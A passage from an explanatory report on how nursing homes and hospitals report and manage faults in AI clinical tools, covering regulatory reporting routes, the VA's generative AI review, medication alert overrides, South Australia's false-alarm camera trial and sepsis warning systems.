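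The insulin near miss wouldn't go to CQC, but the home could record it through NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*, a national system that receives over 2.5 million event records a year. LFPSE suits AI faults better than CQC's notifications do, because it also covers dangerous situations that staff notice before they cause an error. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, anyone can record an event, including staff of private providers, patients and members of the public. A care home that records Mrs Lindqvist's fall in LFPSE still has to notify CQC separately, because only NHS trusts and NHS Blood and Transplant can notify CQC through the service.

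NHS England's FAQ page, *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, encourages independent providers to connect to the service as soon as possible. But about three-quarters of the records in the older national systems came from hospitals. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting Framework (PSIRF) Standards*, a study of how to adapt NHS incident reporting and learning standards for care homes, notes that the development of those standards bypassed care homes. A fault that occurs mainly in care homes could therefore take longer to stand out in the national data.

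If the falls software is a medical device, staff can also report it through the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs for problems with medicines and devices, including software and AI. Reporting is voluntary for care staff, but manufacturers have a legal duty to report serious incidents. Of the three English routes, this one is the most likely to help residents in other homes, because the MHRA can take action over the product, while CQC regulates the home.

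### The United States

US nursing homes come under the same device reporting rules as hospitals. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, the home has 10 working days from becoming aware of it to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer. It has the same time to report a serious injury, such as Mrs Lindqvist's, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer. Reports of malfunctions that injured nobody are voluntary, so the home wouldn't have to report the insulin error to either.

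The rules count user error as one way a device can contribute to harm. Suppose Mr Doyle's nurse had switched off the alarm by accident because the screen was confusing. If his injury was serious enough, the home would have to report it, even though the device worked as its maker intended.

All of this depends on whether the software is legally a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, broadly where health professionals can check the basis of a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely on it. Asking the vendor may be a home's only practical way to find out whether a product counts as a device. If the home files a device report, the product's name won't show whether the AI was at fault, so the written account has to include what the output was and what staff did about it.

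Patient safety organisations can take reports about any software. They collect and analyse safety reports from health care providers under a 2005 federal law, which keeps much of the material confidential and out of lawsuits. Reporting to them is voluntary and doesn't replace mandatory reports. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, but it limits how much detail about a fault can reach other homes that use the same product.

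### The EU duty to stop using a system

The European Union's AI Act will also require some homes to stop using a system that looks dangerous. Article 26(5) applies to deployers of "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes many AI medical devices. If a home has reason to think that such a system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to health, the home must immediately inform the supplier, then the authority.

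Article 73 then gives the supplier up to 15 days to report the incident to the authority, or 10 days if someone died. This period can start when the home becomes aware of the incident, so a home that waits a week before phoning the supplier may use up nearly half of the 15 days. If the home can't reach the supplier, the home must report the incident itself. For AI that is itself a medical device, reports of injuries mostly fall under the EU's existing device rules.

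None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would most likely include pain and falls tools. Homes can use the time to decide what would replace each tool if they had to suspend it outside office hours.

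### A search of US veterans' incident reports

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces. Its staff can use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026 the department's independent watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, warned in a memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that the health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The officials in charge of AI had introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

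The VA Office of Inspector General published its full review, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. Inspectors searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The review doesn't give the search terms or the period covered, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

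Still, the tools very probably caused some errors. Staff had shared 135 prompts (instructions for the chat tools) in an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The review also cites research on AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.5% of sentences contained hallucinations, or content the software made up. Of these hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The software also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Per 1,000 sentences, that is six or seven serious hallucinations and about six serious omissions. The VA's tools may do better or worse, but probably not well enough to explain why the search found nothing.

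A better explanation is that incident reports describe what happened to the patient. The patient safety centre's lead on AI told the inspectors that a manager might choose a category based on the patient's outcome and never identify the AI tool's role. A nursing home would also omit that role if it filed Mrs Lindqvist's case only as "fall with fracture". The VA also can't identify which records AI helped to write, so it can't go back and check.

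VA officials took a light approach because federal policy told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI, and because they saw the chat tools as similar to search engines, with users responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools produce new text, which can end up in the patient's record. They also pointed out that the VA required both testing before use and ongoing monitoring for its Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from clinical visits. The inspectors have the stronger argument, since a wrong dose in a note is equally dangerous whichever tool wrote it.

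The patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes in the reporting system, which the VA shares with the Department of Defense. The request led to no formal decision. After the January memorandum, the centre gained a place on a subcommittee that assesses AI. It also planned an AI category for reports and a campaign to help staff recognise AI-related events. In its formal reply of May 2026, the VA agreed to cover AI risks in its patient safety programmes and to consider stronger safeguards for the chat tools. It agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses are permissible. The target date for all three is April 2027.

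A care home can add a question to its own incident form without waiting for a national system to change. For example, the form could ask, "Did any software output affect what staff did or didn't do?" The words "or didn't do" cover checks that staff skipped.

### Why staff don't file reports

Even with a better form, managers would hear about only some AI faults, because nursing home staff already leave many ordinary problems unreported. For *Making Neglect Invisible*, Lund, Skolbekken and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 staff from 17 Norwegian nursing homes about how they report neglect. Participants agreed that staff should promptly report anything that threatened a resident's life or health. When a problem, even a medication error, had no major consequences, they tended to mention it to a colleague and write nothing down.

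The main reason for not reporting problems was lack of time. One nurse explained that problems usually happen because staff are too busy, and someone then has to find time to write them up without overtime pay. The reporting system was also complicated. Another nurse said that after staff reported a resident's repeatedly missed showers, managers reprimanded them because the matter wasn't serious enough.

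These interviews took place in one region of Norway in 2019 and 2020, and none of them was about AI. But the reasons are ordinary enough that they probably apply in other countries too. Lund and colleagues also cite a review in which fear of negative consequences was the main barrier to reporting by nurses.

AI faults share most of the features that kept staff in Norway from reporting problems. Many cause no immediate harm, and staff can work around them by ignoring the output. Telling a colleague not to trust the score for room 12 feels like dealing with the problem and protects that resident until the end of the shift, but neither the vendor nor the agency nurse who arrives next week learns of the fault. The Norwegian staff did tend to report falls and medication errors, so AI faults will most likely appear in reports of those events, described as something else, as they may have at the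 VA.

Staff also have to notice a wrong output before they can report it. If Mrs Lindqvist had slept through the night, nobody would have known that her score left out the sedative. The manager can take ten recent falls each month and look up what the software showed before each one. This takes perhaps an hour and finds faults that no worker noticed.

AI may also distort the progress notes that investigators rely on. HelloCare (2026), an Australian aged care news site, quotes an interviewee who says that nurses and care workers use ChatGPT to phrase these notes, often because of language barriers. Some don't fully understand the words it gives them, and the wrong word can make it look as if they managed the resident's care incorrectly. This is one person's account, but investigators should ask how staff wrote their notes before holding the wording against them.

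### An AI that sorted incident reports

Software can also cause problems after staff have filed their reports. In *She became a nurse to hold a hand*, a guest article on an Australian trade site, Riley describes a mid-sized residential provider that used AI to classify and prioritise incoming incident reports. Quality staff trusted the classifications and cut back their own reviews. Nobody was assigned to check the output, and nobody was clearly responsible for escalating cases.

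The AI repeatedly classified falls in one wing as low severity. No one escalated them, and the deadline for reporting them to the regulator passed. The provider discovered the problem only at a scheduled audit, and formal compliance findings followed.

Riley doesn't name the provider, so outsiders can't check the story. Riley is also chief executive of Drova, which sells AI software for governance and compliance, and blames the failure on poor coordination, not the technology. The article doesn't specify which type of reportable incident the falls were, which matters because a fall alone isn't reportable in Australia. Still, the account is plausible. It is a case of automation bias among the staff whose job was to catch other people's mistakes. Each fall could also look minor if the software rated it separately, even though the real warning was the number of falls in one wing.

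Riley still favours AI classification as long as a person reviews the results, because it can stop an urgent report from sitting in the wrong queue while the 24 hours run out. The benefit is doubtful for a single home, because at the Sydney homes' average of about five falls a week, a manager can easily read every report. A provider with dozens of homes has a better case for using the software to decide which reports staff read first. The provider could let the AI raise a report's priority but never lower it, and have someone count the falls in each wing every week, however the AI rated them.

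## Medication warnings and fall-detection cameras in nursing homes

Prescribers can dismiss most medication warnings with a click, and care workers can ignore fall alerts. In the early 2000s, researchers found that medication warnings hardly changed what prescribers in long-term care did. In 2021 and 2022, two South Australian facilities tried AI cameras, and staff received so many false alerts that they could no longer answer every alert. At least one unanswered alert was for a real fall.

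### Medication warnings in the early 2000s

In March 2002 a large long-term care facility added warnings to the computer system that its prescribers already used to order drugs. *Prescribers' Responses to Alerts During Medication Ordering* (Judge, Field and colleagues, 2006) followed seven of its units for a year. The software generated warnings in all seven but displayed them in only three. The hidden warnings let the researchers measure how often doctors would have acted without seeing a warning, for example by ordering a blood test.

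The seven units had 445 residents. Prescribers entered 47,997 drug orders, and the software generated 9,414 warnings, about one for every five orders. When warnings were displayed rather than hidden, prescribers were 1.11 times as likely to take an appropriate action, such as cancelling the drug or ordering a recommended test. That would raise a rate of 27 appropriate actions per 100 warnings to 30. The margin of error ranged from no effect to an improvement of about a fifth.

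Warnings about warfarin, or about effects on the brain such as over-sedation, were the most likely to lead to action. Thirteen percent of warnings were about constipation, a side effect of strong painkillers that doctors are unlikely to need reminding of.

Gurwitz, Field and Rochon (2008), in *Effect of computerized provider order entry with clinical decision support*, reported a related trial of whether the warnings prevented harm. The researchers randomly assigned 29 units in two facilities to have the warnings or go without. Pharmacists read the residents' records month by month to find injuries caused by drugs. A computer also searched for signs of such injuries, such as a prescription for vitamin K, which reverses warfarin. Two doctors then judged independently whether a drug had caused each injury and whether it was preventable.

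The warnings made no measurable difference to drug injuries. Gurwitz's slides on the trial, *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry with Clinical Decision Support*, list 10.8 drug injuries per 100 resident-months in units with warnings and 10.4 in units without, though the published figures may differ slightly. The rates for preventable injuries were 4.0 and 3.9. The margin of error for preventable injuries ran from 19% fewer to 32% more with warnings, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

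Gurwitz blamed the number of warnings, their lack of specificity and the lack of clinical information in the software. According to Healthcare Innovation's *The Promise of Health IT to Reduce Adverse Drug Events*, the researchers believed that doctors tended to click straight through the warnings. Timing may also have mattered. In earlier research that Gurwitz cites, 80% of preventable drug injuries involved a failure to monitor the resident and 59% involved an ordering error (some involved both). The software recommended blood tests, but a doctor who sees that advice while ordering a drug can easily forget it three weeks later, when the resident's kidneys are failing.

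### Newer studies in long-term care

Those systems are more than twenty years old, but recent Swiss evidence gives little sign that newer ones are better. For *Proactive Geriatric Medication Management and Deprescribing Efforts in Swiss Nursing Home Residents*, Gsell, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) ran the prescriptions of 56 residents of four homes through a checking program called pharmavista. The residents' median age was 91. The program generated an average of 12.7 warnings per resident, of which only 0.3 were in the most serious category.

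A medical student and a senior clinical pharmacologist compared every warning with the resident's records. Doctors then visited the residents and made lasting changes to the medicines of 49 of the 56, so the prescriptions needed attention. But the warnings based on the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that are often unsuitable for older people, contributed nothing clinically relevant to reducing medicines. The software had no information about how a resident had reacted to a drug in the past or what the resident wanted from treatment. Nurses who had known residents for a long time often had this information and suggested useful changes. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the team that judged the warnings also managed the medicines.

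Pharmavista also has a filter for the Beers warnings, which is on by default. Residents had an average of 0.9 of these warnings each with the filter on and 4.8 with it off. Doctors who dismissed every Beers warning would therefore record about five times as many overrides with the filter off, even though their prescribing was the same.

Dutch-style rule systems that combine data on drugs and blood results have had similar trouble. The review *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities* describes one with 39 rules. Only three of the rules led to action on more than 10% of their alerts, and two never led to any. The percentages include repeat alerts, so a doctor who sensibly left a dose unchanged could appear to ignore the software repeatedly.

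Prescribers in long-term care respond to some medication warnings. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* covers 555,626 encounters in which software raised an alert about opioids or benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives). The alerts influenced 18.1% of decisions overall. The rate was highest among long-term care prescribers, at 35.1%, compared with 11.1% in emergency medicine. These alerts concern specific risks, such as a patient requesting an early refill, and doctors in long-term care may have more time to act on them.

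### What an override rate can and can't establish

The largest collection of override rates comes mainly from hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. Even a rate of 96% can't on its own establish whether the doctors were reckless or the software was useless.

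A manager can't tell from override rates alone whether the overrides were appropriate. In two studies, doctors in one intensive care unit overrode about 87% of warnings about drug interactions, and doctors in another overrode about 92%. Reviewers judged none of the overrides in the first unit appropriate, but 82% of those in the second.

Reviewers usually judge an override by first setting written criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published research. They then read the patient's chart to check whether the doctor's reason is valid. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, different reviewers mostly reached the same verdict, so they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient or too strict.

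Doctors most often explained their overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Suppose a doctor overrides a warning about taking an antibiotic with warfarin because she "will monitor". If she books a blood test for three days later, both the warning and the override were correct. If she forgets, the override log looks the same, but the resident may bleed. If the resident stopped taking warfarin last month, the software used an outdated medicines list and should not have raised the warning. For this reason, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, judged separately whether each alert should have appeared and whether the doctor was right to override it.

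Researchers also disagree about what counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an alert as overridden when a doctor withdrew the order after seeing the alert but placed an identical order within 48 hours. A simpler count would have recorded that alert as successful.

Some systems record queries as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, but the most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Others planned to review the chart or talk to the patient. The software gave these doctors no better way to record that they were querying the alert.

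Past use of a drug also makes a large difference to how often doctors override warnings about it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the record showed earlier use of these painkillers, but only about 4% when it did not. They evidently took past use as reassurance. That is reasonable for an allergy but less so here, since a painkiller can damage the stomach or kidneys after years without trouble.

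The override rate can also depend on how hard the software makes it to continue past an alert. Asking doctors for a reason may not stop many of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital study, found that the system successfully intercepted 3.06% of prescriptions when doctors had recorded a reason for keeping the original, against 40.87% when they hadn't. Poly and colleagues note that alerts doctors can't bypass might reduce inappropriate overrides, but advise using them sparingly. A wrong alert that a doctor can't bypass may delay a drug the resident needs.

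A high override rate can still be harmful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that alert fatigue can turn overriding into a habit. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

### South Australia's camera trial

Medication warnings at least reach someone who is already thinking about the drug. A fall alert calls a care worker away from another resident.

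In 2015 a woman hid a camera in her parent's room at an Adelaide nursing home and recorded abuse by a carer, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in 'botched' aged care CCTV trial* (2022). The case led SA Health, South Australia's health department, to trial cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms at two of its own sites from March 2021 to March 2022. The sites were Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. InnovationAus' *'Botched' aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of the 57 residents, or their guardians, agreed to have the bedroom devices switched on.

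The AI monitored video and audio for falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". When it detected one, it sent a text message to an operator at a monitoring centre elsewhere, who contacted staff at the home so that someone could go and look. Alalouff explains in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that the operators did not view any footage, so they could not tell a fall from a nurse kneeling down and could only pass the alert on.

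Letting operators see the pictures would have removed many false alerts, but it would have let strangers watch residents using the toilet or being washed. Privacy was already a concern in the trial. When the state later held a consultation, Dementia Australia declined to endorse a broad surveillance programme in residential aged care on the evidence available (*Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia Oct 2022*, 2022).

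The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial for SA Health, found that the system had raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events. That is about 33 a day across the two sites. SA Health and the homes had expected about 10, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Staff sometimes paused the alerts because they couldn't keep up, so the daily number was probably higher when the system was running. A few of the 12,000 may have been real, for example if a resident got back up before anyone arrived, but PwC attributed a high percentage to staff crouching.

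Carers often drop to one knee to help a resident, and the cameras mistook this for a fall. The problem worsened in October 2021, when the project added an alert for "sit falls" and false alerts rose sharply. The AI also mistook objects, such as a coat over a chair, for people until the supplier fixed the fault.

The cameras also missed most of the events they were meant to detect. They detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% in the last three months of the trial. A home that relied on the cameras and cut back its own checks would have been much less safe.

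In those final months, when the AI was performing best, staff could no longer respond to every alert. PwC found at least one case in which nobody responded to an alert for a real fall. The state government confirmed this in a written answer, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (Parliament of South Australia, 2022). PwC described staff as having more alerts than they could answer, whereas news coverage described them as ignoring the alert.

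Staff told the evaluators that false alerts delayed care and medication. Some employees who joined after the launch didn't know about the trial. Others disliked alerts labelled "violence", which implied that they were abusing residents when they were doing their jobs.

Most residents were unconcerned by the false alerts, and some found the extra visits comforting. The opposition's spokesperson on ageing defended the trial, saying it was better to attend to residents too much than to do nothing. But the extra attention left less for other residents, and PwC found no evidence that the cameras had made care better or worse.

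The trial cost A$839,564, against a budget of A$785,000. By September 2022 the cameras had been switched off but were still in place. PwC did not test the technology's underlying capability, and it thought the project may have allowed too little time to adapt the system to aged care, even though calibration had taken four months. The results are therefore better evidence about introducing an untrained system into a working home than about what cameras can do in 2026.

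### Why most fall alerts are false

Even a well-trained detector can raise more false alarms than real ones, because falls are much rarer than movements that resemble them. At the Sydney homes' rate of about three falls per resident a year, a hypothetical home with 40 residents would have roughly 120 falls a year. If just under a third happened at night, there would be about one every ten nights.

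Now assume that each resident's sensor picks up ten harmless movements a night that look something like a fall, such as sitting down heavily or reaching for a slipper. That is 4,000 movements in ten nights. The detector catches 90% of falls and correctly dismisses 98% of the harmless movements, so it raises false alerts for the other 2%. The share of alerts that are real is:

(1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 4,000 × 0.02) = 0.9 ÷ 80.9 ≈ 1.1%

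About one alert in 90 is for an actual fall. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the detector as 98% accurate, because it classifies nearly all movements correctly.

The night staff get eight false alerts a shift. South Australia's average works out to about seven per site over ten hours, if the alerts are spread evenly through the day and night. If it takes five minutes to walk over, look and return, eight alerts take 40 minutes. The interruptions cause more trouble than the lost time. Suppose an alert comes from the far end of the corridor while two care workers are changing a resident who can't safely be left. They have to choose between staying with the resident and responding to an alert that has a one-in-90 chance of meaning someone is on the floor.

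Most staff who get a fall alert while helping another resident would finish with that resident first, and they would nearly always be right. If staff leave one alert in five unanswered, a reviewer who checked those alerts would find that 99% were false. But about once every eight weeks, staff would fail to respond to a detected fall, and the resident would stay on the floor until someone happened to look in.

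Real staff can do better than this because they know the residents. They would run to someone who was unsteady at supper, but might finish what they were doing if the alert came from someone who sets it off every night. This only works if the alert gives the room number and the staff work there regularly, so an agency worker on her first shift could not do it.

Changing the assumptions shows which improvements would help most.

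| Change to the invented home | False alerts in ten nights | Real falls detected in ten nights, on average | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0.9 | 1 in 90 |
| Detector catches every fall | 80 | 1.0 | 1 in 81 |
| Detector raises false alerts for 0.2% of harmless movements, down from 2% | 8 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| Home uses the detector only for the 10 residents who have half the falls | 20 | 0.45 | 1 in 45 |

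Catching every fall barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but cutting false alerts to a tenth makes the system usable. The software might do this by waiting 20 seconds to see whether the person gets up, since a kneeling carer usually will. Limiting the detector to residents at high risk also helps, but staff then have to find the half of falls that happen to other residents themselves.

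### How staff feedback can change the alerts

The South Australian project adjusted its system during the trial. It renamed the "violence" alert "assist" after staff objected. The supplier reduced the microphones' sensitivity because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, and came on site to demonstrate movements for the AI to learn. Most of this happened while staff were answering the alerts. PwC recommended more thorough testing before a system goes live across a whole home, which would spare night staff from doing the testing.

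Before introducing its medication software, Erlangen University Hospital in Germany had several professions evaluate the alerts together and configured them locally (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*). A nursing home whose doctors only visit would struggle to assemble such a group, but it could at least ask its pharmacist which of the vendor's filters are on.

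Once alerts are in use, frequent overrides can help a home decide which rules to examine first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* traces alerts in a hospital to faults in their design. One reminded staff to check the medicines that patients took at home, but it appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Doctors were right to dismiss it, and training them to take alerts more seriously would not have fixed the problem. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, because reviewers found that doctors were often right to override them.

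Nursing homes can collect this kind of feedback as part of ordinary care. *Supporting clinical rules engine in the adjustment of medication (SCREAM)* describes a planned nursing home trial in which software checks each resident's medicines and sends advice to the doctor. The trial would record whether the doctor followed the advice. To correct a faulty rule, the home would also need to know why the doctor declined it.

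Feedback on fall sensors has to be quicker, because staff will not type an explanation eight times a night. A worker could tap one of three options when clearing an alert: a fall, someone moving normally, or nobody there. Afzal, Nguyen and Lau analysed alerts by time and location from sensors in 31 Australian households, including some in residential aged care, in *A mixed methods exploration of temporospatial fall alert patterns*. They wanted to inform fall prevention, but a manager could use the same method to find a badly placed sensor. If one room produces a dozen alerts at half past seven every morning, the sensor is probably detecting the carer who helps the resident dress.

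The manager can then ask the vendor to move the sensor or make it less sensitive. A less sensitive sensor will also miss more falls, so for the next few weeks someone should check every recorded fall in that room to see whether the sensor raised an alert.

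## Sepsis and deterioration warnings in hospitals

In South Australia, the operators who received fall alerts couldn't see the resident, so they could only pass each alert on. Some US hospitals also route alerts through a person before they reach the ward, but they chose experienced nurses, who can read the patient's record and decide whether an alert justifies interrupting a doctor.

Hospitals use software that warns of sepsis or of deterioration more generally. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Deterioration usually means that a patient may soon need intensive care or die. Staff can easily miss the early signs of both, and patients do worse if treatment starts late.

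### How Duke's Sepsis Watch handles an alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina first tried sending automated warnings straight to ward staff. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the health system's innovation group, the warnings did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and they left nurses with serious alarm fatigue.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a system that a hospital launched in its emergency department in November 2018. It sends its warnings to a single nurse. Every five minutes the software checks for patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis, and every hour a machine learning model estimates each patient's risk of developing it. A tablet shows patients as coloured cards, black for those who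 meet the criteria and red for those at high risk.

The nurse with the tablet belongs to the rapid response team, which goes to any patient in the hospital who suddenly gets worse. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor. The nurse moves the patient to a treatment list only if the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis. The nurse then checks that staff give the antibiotics and take the blood samples on time, and calls the bedside nurse if something is missing.

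Duke tuned the software to what one nurse could handle, limiting high-risk alerts to about four an hour. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The department had about 200 visits a day, so roughly one in ten led to a phone call. Duke later stopped the calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treating it.

### When the nurse and the doctor disagree

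In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), eight of the Sepsis Watch nurses and seven emergency doctors describe the nurses' calls to doctors about alerts. A doctor can override an alert by telling the nurse that sepsis isn't a concern, and the nurse has little scope to insist. One nurse wouldn't argue, because the doctors know the patients and the Sepsis Watch nurse is looking at a screen. Another thought it would be hard to push doctors who didn't know the nurses or what they did. Deferring to the doctor makes sense in an emergency department, where the doctor can examine the patient.

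Doctors sometimes asked why the software had rated a patient as high risk. The nurses couldn't tell them, because the model's ratings come without explanations. Duke's clinical leaders had accepted this in exchange for better predictions, partly because the treatment of sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it. That trade-off is reasonable for choosing a treatment, but it makes doctors' questions hard to answer, because the nurse can offer only evidence from the record, which the doctor can also read.

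The software also alerted doctors to cases they already suspected, because the model's inputs include staff actions such as ordering tests. One doctor was ready to bet that every order for blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. A doctor who dismisses that call considers it late rather than wrong.

Other calls came late because some nurses waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to ring. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, a nurse might not get through for an hour or two. The pathway also has no step for patients the software misses, and one doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

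Even doctors who distrusted an alert sometimes watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Those alerts would appear as failures in an override log, though they changed the patient's care. Sandhu and colleagues heard this from 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped to develop the system, so the group may have been less critical of it than their colleagues would be.

### What Sepsis Watch achieved

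Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* quotes preliminary figures on treatment that a Duke manager gave at a conference in 2019. Hospitals are supposed to give patients with sepsis a "bundle" of tests and treatments within fixed times. Duke's compliance with the bundle averaged 28% from 2016 until shortly before the launch, and 63% in a period covering the launch and the following months.

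Comparing the hospital with its own past can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else that changed. The rapid response nurses had been trained on sepsis, one of them was now following up on late antibiotics, and the doctors knew they were being watched. One doctor described imagining the Sepsis Watch team looking down from upstairs.

The baseline before Sepsis Watch also depends on the measure used. Sendak and colleagues report that in the six months to August 2018, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours. The federal bundle also includes items due at six hours, which staff often missed, and this probably explains much of the gap between 51% and 28%. Care was patchy, but better than the 28% figure alone would suggest.

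Around 9% of those patients died in hospital. Duke planned to study deaths as well as treatment, and the trial's registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed. But Duke again planned to compare patients before and after the launch, so even a clear fall in deaths would be hard to attribute to the software.

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in 2019 and has since licensed it commercially to Cohere Med, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026). *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the model predicts sepsis at emergency departments in Ohio. The institute was pleased with the results, but it attributes only about 15% of a deployment's success to the AI and the rest to people, data and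 processes. The percentage is a rule of thumb, though the project's history supports the general idea. Sendak and colleagues put the staff time for Sepsis Watch at about 8,000 hours, excluding students and trainees.

### Sending a nurse to the bedside

At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, a nurse reviews each deterioration alert before ward staff hear about it. The system's Advance Alert Monitor recalculates every hour how likely each ward patient is to need intensive care or die within the next 12 hours. If the risk is high, an alert goes to a remote nurse, who reads the patient's record. If concerned, the remote nurse phones a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and agrees a plan with the doctor.

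Kaiser has better evidence on deaths than Duke does. It introduced its system at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019, so Gabriel Escobar and colleagues could compare patients at hospitals that had it with similarly ill patients at hospitals still waiting for it. Their study, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020, covered hospital stays in which the patient's risk crossed the alert threshold, with 15,487 in the first group and 28,462 in the second. After adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were, they found that patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (margin of error 10% to 22%).

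Patients were not randomly assigned to the system, so other improvements at the hospitals could account for part of the difference. The result also reflects the whole arrangement, including the remote nurses and rapid response teams, so a hospital that bought only the software shouldn't expect the same. The figures stop in early 2019, so they are a weak guide to how the system performs today.

Duke's newer warning system for deterioration also sends a nurse to the bedside. It went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025, on wards one step below intensive care. Every 20 minutes it recalculates each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours and pages a nurse if the risk is above a threshold. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, which joined in January 2026, that nurse reads the record and briefly examines the patient. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls the rapid response team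 and confers with the senior doctor. If the nurse is only concerned, they tell the doctor on call and the bedside nurse. Either way, the nurse who was paged writes a note and keeps the patient on their rounds for the next 24 hours.

| | Sepsis Watch | Advance Alert Monitor | Duke's deterioration warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | Rapid response nurse, away from the patient | Remote nurse | Nurse at the hospital |
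| What that nurse does first | Reads the record | Reads the record | Reads the record, then examines the patient |
| Whom the nurse contacts | Emergency doctor | Rapid response nurse at the hospital | Doctor and bedside nurse, or the rapid response team |
| Who sees the patient because of the alert | Emergency staff, who are already treating the patient | Rapid response nurse | The nurse who received the alert |

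With help from the nurses who receive its pages, Duke excluded patients receiving only comfort care and lengthened the "snooze" after each page from four hours to six. During the snooze, the software sends no more pages about that patient. This spares the nurses repeat alerts, but a patient who looks well at the first check and gets worse two hours later won't set off another page. Everyone on the ward needs to know that, or they may take the lack of a page as a sign that the patient is still well.

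By the middle of 2026, the software had sent 4,517 pages about 1,815 patients at Duke University Hospital, or about 12 a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. At Duke Regional Hospital, the team was comparing alerts with what happened to patients before setting thresholds, and planned to consider how many alerts the nurses could handle. Duke was still studying whether the system prevents patients from deteriorating.

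Studies of similar systems have had mixed results. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of alerts based on continuous monitoring of ward patients, found better survival in 5 of the 12 studies that measured deaths and no significant change in the other 7. In *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation*, deaths fell from 11.5% to 7.8% after a hospital introduced wearable sensors, but with only 1,120 patients the fall could have been due to chance. In May 2026 the FDA approved a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University that the university credits with nearly 20% fewer deaths, according to HealthDay's *FDA approves AI sepsis tool that detects infection hours earlier than doctors* (2026).

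### Nurses who need permission

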